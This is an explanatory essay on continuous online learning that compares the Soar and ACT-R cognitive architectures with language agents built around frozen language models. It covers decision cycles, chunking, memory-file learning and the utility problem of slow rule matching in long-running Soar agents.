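# Continuous Online Learning in Cognitive Architectures and Language Agents

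## The decision cycle, online learning and language agents

Continuous online learning happens while an agent acts, with no separate training phase, so each experience can change what the agent does next. An agent is a program that repeatedly takes in a situation, chooses an action and carries it out; each repetition is a decision cycle. Since the 1970s and 1980s, researchers have built such programs on cognitive architectures, general-purpose designs that let an agent learn on every cycle as a by-product of acting. Most recent agents are instead built around a large language model. These language agents typically leave the model as its developer released it and retain experience by saving text.

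### Cognitive architectures

*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) defines a cognitive architecture as whatever stays constant in an agent over time and across different tasks: its memories, the format of their contents, and the processes that use and alter those contents. It compares an architecture to a building, where the foundation, roof and rooms count as architecture but the furniture does not. An agent's knowledge is like the furniture, so learning can add to it or rearrange it without changing the architecture.

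Soar and ACT-R are the two oldest and most widely used of these designs, according to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). ACT-R comes from a family of systems that began in the late 1970s. Its users mostly want to model people and check their models against human reaction times and error rates. Soar dates from the early 1980s, and its users mostly want to build capable agents. The best-known Soar program simulated fighter pilots in military training exercises.

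ACT-R and Soar share a basic structure. Working memory holds what the agent is currently dealing with, such as its perceptions, goals and unfinished reasoning. Long-term memory holds what it knows, and is divided into procedural memory (how to do things) and declarative memory (facts and experiences). Soar further splits declarative memory into semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for past events. ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, while Soar's has no size limit. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, notes that this makes Soar more convenient for complex agents but less faithful to the limits of human short-term memory.

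Procedural knowledge takes the form of if-then rules, called production rules. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) repeats the classic example of a thermostat: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace. The "if" part tests the contents of working memory, and the "then" part changes those contents or starts an action in the world.

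Soar's decision cycle has five phases, and a toy problem shows how they work together. An agent has to build a tower from blocks, some of which are stacked in the wrong places.

1. Input: Soar copies what the agent perceives into working memory, along with anything it has just retrieved from long-term memory.
2. Elaboration: every rule whose conditions match fires, in parallel with the others. Some rules propose actions, so if three blocks need unstacking, a single proposal rule fires three times and puts three moves on the table. Other rules evaluate the proposals, for instance by rejecting any move that would take a block off the finished part of the tower.
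3. Selection: once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure picks one action from the proposals.
4. Application: further rules carry the action out, here by creating a motor command.
5. Output: Soar sends the command to the motor system, and the cycle returns to input.

Sometimes the rules leave the choice open, because they propose nothing or because they cannot rank what they propose. Soar then reaches an impasse. It sets up a subgoal and works towards a choice using the same cycle one level down. (Soar's rule learning starts from these subgoals.)

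ACT-R's cycle is narrower, with only one rule firing at a time. In the version that Langley and colleagues describe, ACT-R scores each matching rule by multiplying the value of the goal by the rule's chance of achieving it, subtracting the expected cost and adding a little random noise. It then fires the rule with the highest score. When researchers model human behaviour with either system, they assume each step lasts about 50 milliseconds. That is about 72,000 steps an hour, which shows how fine-grained "learning on every cycle" is meant to be.

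### Language models and the harness

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It generates longer passages by repeatedly sampling a token and adding it to the text. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A model is frozen if its weights do not change while it is in use.

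By itself, such a model is what Sumers and colleagues call stateless, meaning that no information persists from one call to the next. Each call's input must therefore include everything about the current job that the model needs. The size of the input is limited by the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output.

A model therefore needs a second program around it, the harness, to work as an agent. Anthropic makes this distinction in the glossary for its coding agent: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent program. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running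 a command on the user's machine. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model's output contains a message for the user and no further tool call.

Each pass through this loop is a decision cycle in the same sense as Soar's, though much coarser. The prompt grows with every pass. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, which may fill the context window. Harnesses therefore use compaction, replacing the long history with a shorter summary. An agent can also save information in a memory file, which the harness loads into the prompt in later sessions.

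Language agents clearly resemble Soar, and Anthropic even describes the context window as the working memory for a session. But the two divide what is fixed from what can change very differently. Soar's fixed part contains no knowledge of any task, and the Soar Manual's *The Soar Architecture* states that Soar cannot solve any problem without added procedural knowledge. In a language agent, the fixed part includes the weights, which contain nearly everything the agent knows about programming, English or the world. Soar can therefore revise all of its knowledge without changing its architecture, while a language agent whose model is held constant cannot revise most of what it knows and has to add whatever it learns on top.

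### Weights, state and updates

A small piece of notation makes it possible to compare these systems. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of whether agents improve over a series of professional assignments, write any learning step as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and s is the stored state, which is everything the agent retains outside the weights. The experience e is what the agent learns from. In the simplest case it is one action, the observation that followed, and any reward, but it can also include many interactions. The update rule U turns the old pair (θ, s) into the new one. It could be a training algorithm that adjusts weights or a few lines of code that append a note to a file. The subscript n counts updates, not actions, because an agent may act many times between updates.

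With a frozen model the equation shrinks to

$$U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n) = (\theta_n, s_{n+1})$$

so that all learning happens in s. That doesn't make the agent itself frozen. The probability that it takes a given action depends on θ, on the harness and on s together, and a change in s alone can be enough to change what the agent does.

In the same notation, θ is empty for Soar because its rules are not neural network weights, and every rule it learns counts as a change to s. Soar is the textbook case of an agent that learns all the time, yet it changes only s, just like a language agent with a frozen model and a notes file. So "the weights never change" can't be the only complaint against language agents. The kind of content in s also matters a lot. A learned rule in Soar fires whenever its conditions match, while a sentence in a file has an effect only if the harness puts it into the context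 window and the model then uses it.

People also use the terms for learning loosely. Online learning means learning from each experience as it arrives, while the agent is acting. The term refers to timing, and as Zhao and colleagues point out, the update can go to θ, to s or to both. Continual learning means lasting updates to an agent during deployment, ideally without losing existing abilities. Either can occur without the other. A program that tracks a drifting sensor reading and forgets last week's values learns online but accumulates nothing. Retraining a deployed model every month on the previous month's work, while preserving its old skills, is continual learning but not online learning.

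In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by its input, with the weights unchanged. A model given three worked examples of an unfamiliar format in its prompt will often produce a fourth, but the effect disappears when the examples are removed. Zhao and colleagues argue that this supports continual learning only when something retains the relevant experience and brings it back into later contexts, which the harness must do.

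### The build flag

Suppose a language agent is working on a software project that will not build. The agent reinstalls a library, clears a cache, tries an older compiler and reads many misleading error messages. After an hour of failed attempts, it finds that the project builds only with a certain command-line flag, which no documentation mentions. This example is invented, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists running builds among everyday uses.

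The discovery is one short fact that took an hour to find but is easy to use. It holds for this project and perhaps no other, and it may stop holding once somebody repairs the build script. A good learning mechanism would save the agent that hour next time without making it add the flag in every project or keep adding it after the repair.

Four questions bring out what any given mechanism does with such a discovery.

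- What changes? It may be the weights, a rule, a line in a file, or the code of the harness itself.
- When does it change? A Soar agent that learns a new verb from a human instructor can use the resulting rule immediately, as *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes. Retraining a model might come weeks after the experience.
- What triggers the change? Some mechanisms run automatically on every cycle. Others wait for the agent to choose to save something, or for a person or a schedule to start the process.
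- How long does it last? This needs asking separately because s covers things with very different lifespans, from the text in the context window to files that nobody ever deletes.

At a minimum, the agent runs the build with the flag, the build succeeds, and the harness appends the output to the prompt. This changes part of s immediately and automatically, and the agent will probably use the flag without trouble for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning. It lasts until the session ends, or less if compaction drops the detail from the summary. If the agent has saved nothing by then, the next session starts with the same θ and no trace of the flag in s, and the agent may repeat the hour of failed attempts.

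### The charge against language agents

The following sections test the thesis that language agents ignore what cognitive architectures taught about learning, which is that an agent should learn from what it does as it does it, on every cycle, without having to stop and decide to. The thesis combines a claim about how language agents work with a claim that they are worse for it, and the first could be true without the second.

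Sumers and colleagues openly modelled their framework for language agents on Soar, including its separate memories and decision cycle, but they changed how learning happens. In their framework, writing to long-term memory is one of the actions an agent can select, so a cycle that ends in learning does not also end in acting on the world. Laird, by contrast, describes Soar's procedural and episodic learning as automatic. An agent that has to choose to learn may fail to do so, and it has to judge what is worth keeping when it may not yet know.

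How much this matters is an empirical question. If one line in a memory file saves the agent the second hour about as reliably as a learned rule would, the criticism is correct but minor. It becomes serious if long tasks involve many things worth learning that no one thinks to write down or that can't be expressed in a sentence.

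## What Soar and ACT-R learn on each cycle

### Where the claim comes from

The case for learning on every cycle began as a claim about people. Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, argued in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) that psychology had many small theories of separate abilities and needed theories that covered the whole range. His *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992) presents Soar as evidence that such a theory is feasible and does not rule out rival theories.

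*Symbolic architectures for cognition* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1989) explains why learning belongs in any such theory. The chapter lists ten requirements that shape human thought, the seventh of which is that people must learn from their environment, "not occasionally but continuously and not a little but a lot". Learning is also one of the twelve criteria that John Anderson and Lebiere, of the ACT-R project, later distilled from Newell's requirements.

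The argument for continuous learning is that the world changes, so nobody can supply an agent in advance with everything it will need to know. New information also arrives at a pace the agent does not control. Newell and colleagues compare this to a bathtub with the tap running, where on average as much water must drain away as flows in. The inflow is experience, and the outflow is experience that the agent has turned into knowledge. Because experience never stops arriving, the agent never gets a quiet period in which to catch up.

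Taken strictly, this argument supports something weaker than learning on every cycle. An agent that can store raw experience and has regular idle hours could also keep up, for instance by working through the day's events at night. Only the premise that new experience never stops arriving rules that out. That premise suits a robot working among moving people better than a program that edits files, since the files mostly stay as they are while the program is paused.

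Newell and colleagues also note that an ordinary computer program saves something only if the programmer includes an instruction to do so. Soar and Act* (the predecessor of ACT-R) separate storage in long-term memory from the deliberate steps of doing a task, so they acquire knowledge "without deliberate effort or choice".

That idea carried over into the Common Model of Cognition, which Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed in 2017 as an abstract specification of what Soar, ACT-R and similar architectures share. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) restate the model and write that long-term memories have "automatic learning mechanisms that incrementally modify and extend their contents", meaning that each experience makes a small change to what is already there. The model assumes three kinds of learning: compiling reasoning into new procedures, reinforcement learning, and learning facts.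 In his comparison of ACT-R and Soar, Laird adds that both architectures attach numbers to memories and rules, recording, for example, how recently and how often the agent used them, and update those numbers as a side effect of ordinary processing. The agent cannot read or set these numbers.

The Common Model describes human-like minds. In *Learning Fast and Slow*, Laird and Mohan (2018) make the further claim that artificial agents ought to work the same way: learning in a general autonomous agent must be "ubiquitous, on line, and not disruptive when task demands are high". They state this as a requirement and offer no experiment comparing agents that meet it with agents that don't.

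### One Soar cycle

Soar has four ways of adding to or revising its long-term memory that act at different points in the cycle. One of Laird's running examples, a robot that has to pick up an object, can illustrate all four.

The input phase adds no new long-term knowledge. In the elaboration phase, rules propose turning left and moving forward. Soar calls these proposed actions operators. If no rule ranks one above the other, the selection phase fails and Soar opens a substate, which is the subgoal described earlier. In the substate, the robot uses an internal model of its movements to imagine each option, and finds that moving forward would leave it closer to the object. A rule in the substate therefore creates a preference for moving forward and places it in the original state.

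That preference is a result, and chunking runs whenever a substate produces a result. Soar keeps a trace of which rules fired in the substate and which working-memory elements each rule tested. Chunking follows the trace backwards from the rule that created the preference. If that rule tested something in the original state, such as the object's position, that element becomes a condition of a new rule. If it tested something that existed only in the substate, such as the imagined position after the move, chunking goes back to the rule that produced that element and repeats the procedure. It stops when it has traced everything back to elements of the original state. The preference becomes the "then" part of the new rule.

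The robot now has a rule roughly like this: if the object is straight ahead and both moves are available, prefer moving forward. The next time the situation comes up, the rule fires with the others during elaboration and no impasse occurs. Once the impasse is over, Soar deletes the contents of the substate except its results, so the rule is what remains of that reasoning in procedural memory.

Chunking can create any type of rule that Soar uses, and the impasse determines which. A tie between operators yields rules that evaluate them. If the robot had no operators to choose from, it would learn a rule that proposes one, and if it had chosen an operator but had no rule for carrying it out, it would learn a rule that applies it. The decisions inside the substate must be deterministic, meaning that the same situation always gives the same result, so Soar doesn't use chunking when numeric preferences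 settled those decisions.

Those numeric preferences belong to reinforcement learning. Some evaluation rules carry a number, usually written Q, that estimates how much future reward will follow from choosing a certain operator in a certain situation. After the operator has applied, Soar corrects the estimate using the reward it received and the estimate for the operator it selects next. For a single rule, in the standard notation for this method (SARSA, one of two variants that Soar supports), the update is

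$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r + \gamma Q' - Q)$$

where r is the reward, Q′ is the estimate for the next operator, α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts rewards that lie further ahead. With illustrative values of Q = 2, r = 0, Q′ = 5, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, one update gives

$$2 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 2) = 2.25$$

The robot received no reward on this step, but the estimate for the move rose because the move led to a state with higher expected reward. In this way, a reward at the end of a task gradually raises the estimates for earlier steps. Soar can correct the estimate for one action only after it has chosen the next, so learning lags behaviour by one decision. The estimates influence a choice only when the other preferences do not settle it. A programmer can therefore include a rule that rejects any move causing a collision, and changes in the estimates will not override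 it.

During the application phase, the robot can also store a fact in semantic memory, such as the presence of a bin in the next room, but only if one of its rules triggers this. Laird reports that, as of 2022, Soar had no automatic mechanism for learning facts, although it automatically updates the numbers that make some facts easier to retrieve than others. In 2018, Laird and Mohan called this direct storage by rules "a temporary anomaly" and said they were working on a replacement.

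Finally, at the end of each decision, Soar records an episode, which is a snapshot of the top-level state without any substates. To save space, it stores only what has changed since the previous episode. Episodic memory doesn't generalise. It can record that the robot moved forward at a given moment and then reached the object, but Soar has to reason about the episode later to draw a lesson from it. The robot can retrieve an episode by giving a partial description of it, then step forwards or backwards through the episodes around it.

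### One ACT-R cycle

Three kinds of change can follow each 50-millisecond cycle of ACT-R, according to Laird's comparison.

ACT-R's most frequent kind of learning is storing facts. Whenever it clears a working-memory buffer, it moves the item there into declarative memory. (ACT-R's users call these items chunks, but in Soar a chunk is a learned rule.) Storing an item also updates its activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the item has come up. ACT-R never deletes a fact, but it can't retrieve one whose activation is too low, so the agent effectively forgets it.

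Rule utilities, the scores ACT-R uses to choose among matching rules, change less often. They stay the same until a reward arrives, and ACT-R then updates the utility of every rule that has fired since the previous reward.

ACT-R also creates new rules through production compilation. When two rules fire one after the other, ACT-R can merge them into a single rule that skips the step between them. Suppose one rule requests the sum of 3 and 4 from declarative memory and the next writes down the answer. The merged rule writes 7 without a retrieval. It starts with a low utility, so ACT-R keeps choosing the original pair at first. Each time the pair fires and produces the same merged rule again, that rule's utility rises, and after enough repetitions ACT-R chooses it instead.

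Soar can use a rule learned through chunking after a single experience, the next time the rule's conditions match, whereas ACT-R has to learn a rule several times first. ACT-R's approach suits a model of human cognition, since people usually need practice before a skill becomes automatic. Laird notes that researchers who wanted Soar to reproduce human skill learning closely had to modify it so that it also learned a rule several times before using it. It is less clear which approach is better for an agent that has to get work done, because learning from a single experience saves time when the rule is right but makes a mistake permanent just as quickly when the rule is wrong.

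### The build flag in Soar

The software project that builds only with an undocumented flag is an awkward case for chunking, because chunking compiles reasoning and the agent spent most of its hour running commands and waiting for results. According to Laird, rule compilation in Soar and ACT-R cannot compile away interactions with the environment, so the successful build does not by itself produce a rule to use the flag.

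A Soar agent that can already propose build commands and recall its own past could learn such a rule as follows.

1. The agent tries the flag and the build succeeds. At the end of that decision, episodic memory stores a snapshot with the project, the command and the result.
2. The next day the agent has to build the project again. Its rules propose the plain command and several variants, including the one with the flag. Nothing ranks them, so there is a tie and Soar opens a substate.
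3. In the substate, a rule searches episodic memory for a successful build of this project. The snapshot comes back, and another rule creates a preference for the command with the flag.
4. Chunking traces the preference back to the original state. The reasoning depended on the goal of building, the name of the project and the presence of the flagged command among the proposals, so these become the conditions of a new rule.
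5. On the third build the rule fires during elaboration, and the agent uses the flag without looking anything up.

Most of the time saved came from the snapshot, which replaced an hour of failed attempts with one retrieval. Chunking then made the retrieval unnecessary. But the snapshot was useful only because the agent had a rule for searching its past when it was stuck. Without that rule, the agent might have spent another hour rediscovering the solution, even with a complete record of yesterday's discovery.

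Whether the learned rule applies only to this project depends on the reasoning in step 3. The rule mentions the project because the search used the project's name. If the agent had reasoned only from the wording of an error message, the rule would add the flag in any project that produced the same error. Laird says that the current version of chunking ensures that rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, and general without being over-general. This guarantee covers the compilation, not the reasoning itself, so if the agent has drawn the wrong conclusion, chunking will preserve it.

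The repaired build script is a harder case because the rule's conditions don't refer to the script, so the rule keeps firing after the repair. Soar can forget learned rules that it rarely uses, but an agent that builds the project every morning uses this one daily. The rule is easier to correct if the substate produces a numeric preference, because chunking then creates a rule with a number that reinforcement learning can keep adjusting. If builds started to fail with the flag, reinforcement learning would lower the number. If the flag has merely become unnecessary, the builds still succeed, and the agent has no reason to stop using it unless someone has written a reward rule that penalises needless flags.

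ACT-R would first store the discovery as a fact. The item linking the project to the flag enters declarative memory when its buffer clears, and the agent retrieves it in later builds. A compiled rule replaces this retrieval only after repeated use. If the agent then doesn't work on the project for months, the item's activation may fall too low for retrieval, and the agent would have to find the flag again.

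### Automatic learning and learning by choice

In the Soar version, the snapshot and the new rule formed automatically, but the agent itself searched the past. Laird and Mohan build their account of learning around this distinction. Their Level 1 consists of the mechanisms built into the architecture, such as chunking or the reinforcement update. These run all the time and take no effort, and the agent cannot choose to learn something at Level 1 or refuse to learn it.

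Level 2 consists of strategies that the agent chooses because it expects to learn from them, such as repeating a phone number aloud to remember it or studying flash cards. A Level 2 strategy is a task like any other, so it competes for time with the agent's other tasks, but it can draw on planning, analogy, conversation, or memories of events far apart in time. Level 1 mechanisms, which Laird and Mohan call "prisoners to the agent's ongoing experience", can't direct the agent toward useful experience.

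On their account, Level 2 adds no learning mechanisms of its own. Repeating the phone number produces a series of experiences, which the automatic mechanisms store. Laird and Mohan distinguish such strategies from ordinary information-gathering. An agent that looks up a command because it needs it now may well learn it, but only as a by-product.

Rosie, a robotic agent written in Soar, learns new tasks from a human instructor. It has learned more than thirty puzzles and games, along with navigation and delivery tasks, without a separate module for learning tasks. When Rosie lacks the definition of a task, Soar detects an impasse and Rosie asks the instructor. When it knows the goal but not how to reach it, it searches for a solution internally and asks for advice if the search fails. After succeeding with the instructor's help, Rosie replays the experience from episodic memory and works out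 why its steps led to success. Later tasks take significantly less time to learn when they share concepts or subgoals with earlier ones.

Rosie has a very simple rule for when to learn: it always asks, and it always does its review immediately after the task. Laird and Mohan concede that in more realistic settings an agent would sometimes have to postpone the review for more urgent work. A postponed review might never happen. Any Level 2 strategy has this weakness, even in a cognitive architecture.

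A language agent that decides to write a note is also following a Level 2 strategy, which is acceptable under Laird and Mohan's scheme. They would object to an agent that had only such strategies, with no automatic and lasting mechanism underneath. The same criticism applies to Soar's semantic memory, since facts enter it only when the agent stores them. The contrast between cognitive architectures and language agents is therefore less sharp than the slogan about learning on every cycle implies.

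### What integration with performance requires

Almost any learning system could be called "integrated with performance." Turning the descriptions above into four conditions helps make the phrase a usable standard.

Continuous online learning requires a program to learn while it acts, with no separate training phase and no downtime for updates. Soar meets this condition, and Laird mentions agents that have run for 30 days without interruption.

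What the agent learns must be usable on the next cycle. A rule that Soar learns by chunking meets this condition, and so does an ACT-R fact, since the agent can retrieve it once it is in memory. A compiled ACT-R rule meets it only formally, because the rule exists right away but ACT-R rarely selects it until practice has raised its utility.

The time spent learning on each cycle must be bounded, because an agent in the physical world can't stop to process what just happened. Laird puts the limit for real-time behaviour at around 50 milliseconds per decision and reports that Soar stays within it even with millions of items in long-term memory. He also reports that the analysis needed to create a chunk takes little time compared with the time it saves. This bound is still the hardest condition to guarantee when an agent runs for a long time, because the time needed to retrieve old episodes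 grows slowly as they accumulate, and learned rules can slow the agent down.

The agent's activity must trigger the learning. Learning starts when the agent resolves an impasse, receives a reward or completes a decision, and nobody has to judge beforehand whether the experience is worth keeping. Soar's semantic memory does not meet this condition, although it can meet the other three.

An agent can learn continuously without learning something on every cycle. Soar and ACT-R can learn on any cycle if the user has switched on their learning mechanisms, but most of these mechanisms change nothing on many cycles.

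| Mechanism | Cycles on which it adds or changes nothing |
|---|---|
| Soar: chunking | No substate produced a result |
| Soar: reinforcement learning | No rule with a numeric estimate supported the chosen operator |
| Soar: storing facts | No rule asked for anything to be stored |
| Soar: episodic memory | None, though an episode holds little if little has changed |
| ACT-R: storing facts | No buffer was cleared |
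| ACT-R: rule utilities | No reward arrived |
| ACT-R: compiled rules | The last two rules could not be merged into a deterministic one |

In its early years Soar learned even more selectively. Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, analyse a version that learned only through chunking. Newell and colleagues acknowledge that something the agent perceived could enter long-term memory only if the agent used it in a subgoal. Much of what the agent saw therefore never entered long-term memory. *Soar (A. Newell et al.)*, a reference entry on Newell's theory, puts the average rate at half a chunk per second. At 50 milliseconds a cycle, that is one new rule about every 40 cycles.

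The rate should also fall as an agent gets better at its job, because chunking needs impasses and every chunk removes the cause of one. A Soar agent that has fully mastered a task completes it without opening a substate, so it learns no new rules, although it still records episodes. This is desirable for a stable task, but it also means that the agent gets no automatic prompt to revise a rule that has become out of date unnoticed, as with the repaired build script.

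In 1990, Newell rated Soar "yes" for learning from its environment and experience. Three decades later, Laird changed the rating to "partial". Every Soar agent has the learning mechanisms available, but its designers have to build it with learning in mind. An agent without the language and task knowledge that the Soar agent Rosie starts with doesn't learn new tasks from scratch. Laird also lists kinds of automatic learning that Soar still lacks, including learning facts, learning to recognise new perceptual categories, and learning to predict the effects of its own actions.

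## What learning on every cycle costs a long-running Soar agent

A rule that Soar learns by chunking saves time only when it fires, but it stays in procedural memory and can slow every later cycle. An agent that keeps learning may therefore become slower than it was before it learned anything. Researchers call this the utility problem, a term that goes back to Steven Minton's work in the 1980s.

An invented case shows how small the margin can be. A task takes 1,000 cycles of 1 millisecond each. The agent learns a rule that removes 100 of those cycles but adds c milliseconds to each of the remaining 900. Learning the rule pays off only if

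$$900\,(1 + c) < 1000$$

which means that c has to stay below about 0.11 milliseconds. At 0.01 milliseconds the task takes 909 milliseconds, and the agent keeps most of the saving. At 0.2 milliseconds it takes 1,080 milliseconds, so the agent is slower even though it does less.

This assumes that the rule helps every time. If it helps with only one task in ten, it still slows the agent during the other nine, and the most time it can add to each cycle without slowing the agent overall drops to about 0.01 milliseconds. Even if each rule adds only a thousandth of a millisecond, a thousand of them would double the length of every cycle, so together they would have to halve the number of cycles to make up for the delay.

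*Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) states the general condition that the total benefit of applying learned knowledge must exceed the total computation spent testing whether it applies. Minton's system, PRODIGY, used explanation-based learning, which turns an explanation of one solved example into a general rule. (Chunking is a form of the same method.) PRODIGY estimated how much computation each new rule would use and save from the example that had produced it, and later checked the estimate against actual use. In one set of problems, PRODIGY kept 69 rules based on these estimates, but only 19 turned out to be useful, as Kennedy and De Jong (2003) report in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*. This is a problem for automatic learning, because a mechanism that adds a rule as soon as it has a result has very little evidence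 of how useful the rule will be.

### How Rete matches rules

Soar uses an algorithm called Rete (Latin for "network") to find out which rules apply. Rete saves its results and updates them only where working memory has changed, whereas the simplest method would compare every condition of every rule with everything in working memory on every cycle.

*Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (Doorenbos, 1995) explains Rete with a small blocks example. Working memory holds nine facts, such as "B1 is on B2" and "B3 is red". A rule has three conditions: block x is on block y, y is to the left of block z, and z is red.

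1. For each condition, Rete keeps a list of the facts that satisfy it on its own. Four facts have the form "x is on y", two have the form "y is left of z", and two describe something red.
2. Rete joins the first two lists, keeping only pairs that agree on y. Two pairs survive. In one, B1 is on B2 and B2 is left of B3. In the other, B1 is on B3 and B3 is left of B4.
3. Rete joins these pairs with the list of red things. B3 is on that list and B4 isn't, so one complete match remains and the rule can fire.

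The pairs in step 2 are partial matches, and Rete stores them for later cycles. When a new fact arrives, Rete adds it to the lists where it belongs and redoes only the joins that use those lists. Rules that begin with the same conditions share the joins for those conditions.

A learned rule can therefore take very little computation to match if changes in working memory rarely affect its conditions. It takes much more if it produces a great many partial matches. A large set of rules can also take a lot of computation even when each rule takes little, because every change affects so many of them. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* treats slow individual rules and large rule sets as separate parts of the utility problem, and they have had different remedies.

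### Expensive chunks

Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the number of actions Soar's rules carried out and the time per action on eight small tasks, before and after chunking. Chunking cut the number of actions in every task by a factor of between 5 and 14. Four tasks ran at least five times faster, but the other four took as long as before or longer.

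The worst result came from a magic-square puzzle. After learning just five rules, Soar needed less than a sixth of the actions, but each action took about 25 times as long, so the whole run took four times as long.

Their grid task shows how one rule can do this. An agent moves between points on a grid, and each point is connected to four neighbours. When Soar works through the problem a move at a time, it considers four options per move. Suppose it reaches a goal four moves away and learns this rule: if a path of four connections leads from here to the goal, prefer the first step of that path. To test the rule, the matcher looks for every such path. It creates 4 partial matches for the first connection, then 16, 64 and 256, which makes 340 on a single step that used to need four. For a path of length p the number is

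$$\frac{4^{p+1} - 4}{3}$$

so it roughly quadruples with each extra move. The 256 paths lead to only 25 different points, so most of this work finds new ways to get to the same places.

When Soar reasons in a substate, it can use advice or rules of thumb to ignore unpromising paths. Chunking moves this search into the Rete matcher, which can't use either and always finds every match.

Tambe and colleagues traced most of the problem to attributes with several values, such as a "connected" attribute that lists all four neighbours of a point on a grid. They proposed allowing only one value per attribute. Each point then needs four attributes (up, down, left and right), and the work of matching a rule grows only in proportion to its number of conditions. They rejected having Soar evaluate its rules and drop those that are slow to match, because a Soar agent can't inspect its own rules, and a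 time limit built into the matcher might, at a critical moment, block a rule that controls an important device.

The restriction worked on the tasks tested. With the original representation, a sliding-tile puzzle took 28.7 seconds before chunking and 34.6 seconds after it. With single-valued attributes, the time fell from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds. But the rules became less general. On the grid, each new rule covers only one route, such as up, right, up, right, and the agent needs 25 of them to cover what one rule covered before. Matching all 25 still takes less work, with 100 partial matches instead of 340. In the experiment, the grid agent needed 142 learned rules instead of 17, and the researchers picked extra practice problems by hand so that it would learn them all, whereas an agent outside the lab would have to wait for the right problems to come up.

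Expensive chunks were also uncommon. Tambe and colleagues found only the four slow tasks among several dozen in Soar's history. The number of rules is a more general concern for an agent that runs for months, and single-valued attributes increase that number.

### A hundred thousand cheap rules

By 1992, a Soar agent called Dispatcher had learned 10,112 rules on top of the 1,819 it started with (Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell, 1992). Dispatcher routes messages through an organisation by querying a database about who can talk to whom. Doorenbos then built a larger test from seven Soar systems, most of them written by other researchers for their own purposes. They included a model of a person assembling circuit boards, a scheduler for a windshield factory and a program that classified radar images. He gave each system randomly generated problems until it had learned at least 100,000 rules.

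With the standard Rete algorithm, matching slowed down in proportion to the number of rules in all seven systems. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 rules made each change to working memory take about ten times as long to process. To check whether the agents' changing behaviour had caused this, Doorenbos replayed one fixed sequence of 100,000 changes against rule sets of different sizes and found the same slowdown.

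This contradicted earlier studies of hand-written rule systems, in which a change to working memory affected only 20 to 30 rules whether the system had hundreds of rules or thousands. Programmers tend to split a problem into small parts and write a few rules for each, so a fact usually matters to only one part. Chunking does not divide problems this way. In one of Doorenbos's systems, which learns to classify objects, every learned rule begins by testing that the current task is to make a prediction, so a change to that fact affects all of them. In a system with 100,000 rules, the average change affected around 10,000.

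Nearly all the resulting work was useless. A join compares two lists and produces no matches if either is empty. On average, each change triggered about 6,300 joins with one list empty and only 14 with items in both. Doorenbos's improved algorithm, Rete/UL, disconnects a join from one list while the other is empty and reconnects it when an item arrives. This reduced the useless joins to about one for every two changes and made matching 44 to 225 times faster at 100,000 rules.

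Doorenbos then compared total solution times on a set of test problems before and after each system had learned at least 100,000 rules. The table gives these times in processor seconds on an early-1990s workstation.

| System | Standard Rete: before learning | Standard Rete: after | Rete/UL: before learning | Rete/UL: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit-board assembly | 805 | 1,641 | 756 | 175 |
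| Message dispatching | 2,330 | 3,253 | 1,950 | 574 |
| Windshield scheduling | 1,256 | 13,278 | 959 | 624 |
| Radar classification | 41 | 1,614 | 32 | 153 |
| Concept learning, fixed feature order | 55 | 2,678 | 55 | 67 |
| Concept learning, random feature order | 57 | 2,254 | 55 | 113 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 343 | 5,531 | 276 | 214 |

With standard Rete, every system was slower after learning, and five of the seven were more than ten times slower. With Rete/UL, learning sped up the four systems whose rules were meant to save time. The other three, whose learning was meant to improve classification accuracy, still slowed down, the radar system nearly fivefold.

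The utility problem comes partly from the matcher, and a better matcher can remove much of it. Doorenbos ran the fixed-order concept learner past a million rules without a significant rise in matching time, but he couldn't guarantee this for every agent. The random-order version represents its facts in the same way and learns the same kind of rule, yet its matching time kept growing in proportion to the number of rules. It differed only in attending to the features of each example in a different order every time, so its rules shared fewer opening conditions. A designer would struggle to foresee that effect. Matching even a single rule is NP-hard in most rule languages, so no known algorithm keeps the worst-case matching time within reasonable bounds.

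Kennedy and De Jong further object that learned rules can also propose new options, which gives the agent more to choose between. Faster matching does not reduce the number of options.

### How much of the learning gets used

Kennedy and De Jong left learning on for long runs in several domains and counted how often Soar used each chunk, or learned rule. In a set of 400 physics problems, Soar learned 1,373 rules and used 55% of them at least once. A concept learner used 46% of its 500 rules, and an agent driving a simulated tank used 58% of its 4,437. The share of rules used more than ten times was much smaller, at 2% for the physics problems, 13% for the concept learner and 25% for the tank agent.

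The runs also tested the expectation that chunking slows as an agent masters its job. A world of four blocks has 5,329 possible problems, but in each of five runs Soar learned its last rule by the 76th problem. A simple tank agent stopped learning within 200 cycles, while a more sophisticated one was still learning after 100,000 actions, though at a falling rate. Whether an agent keeps accumulating rules therefore depends on how much novelty it meets. Doorenbos deliberately gave Dispatcher a new problem every time, which is more demanding than most jobs.

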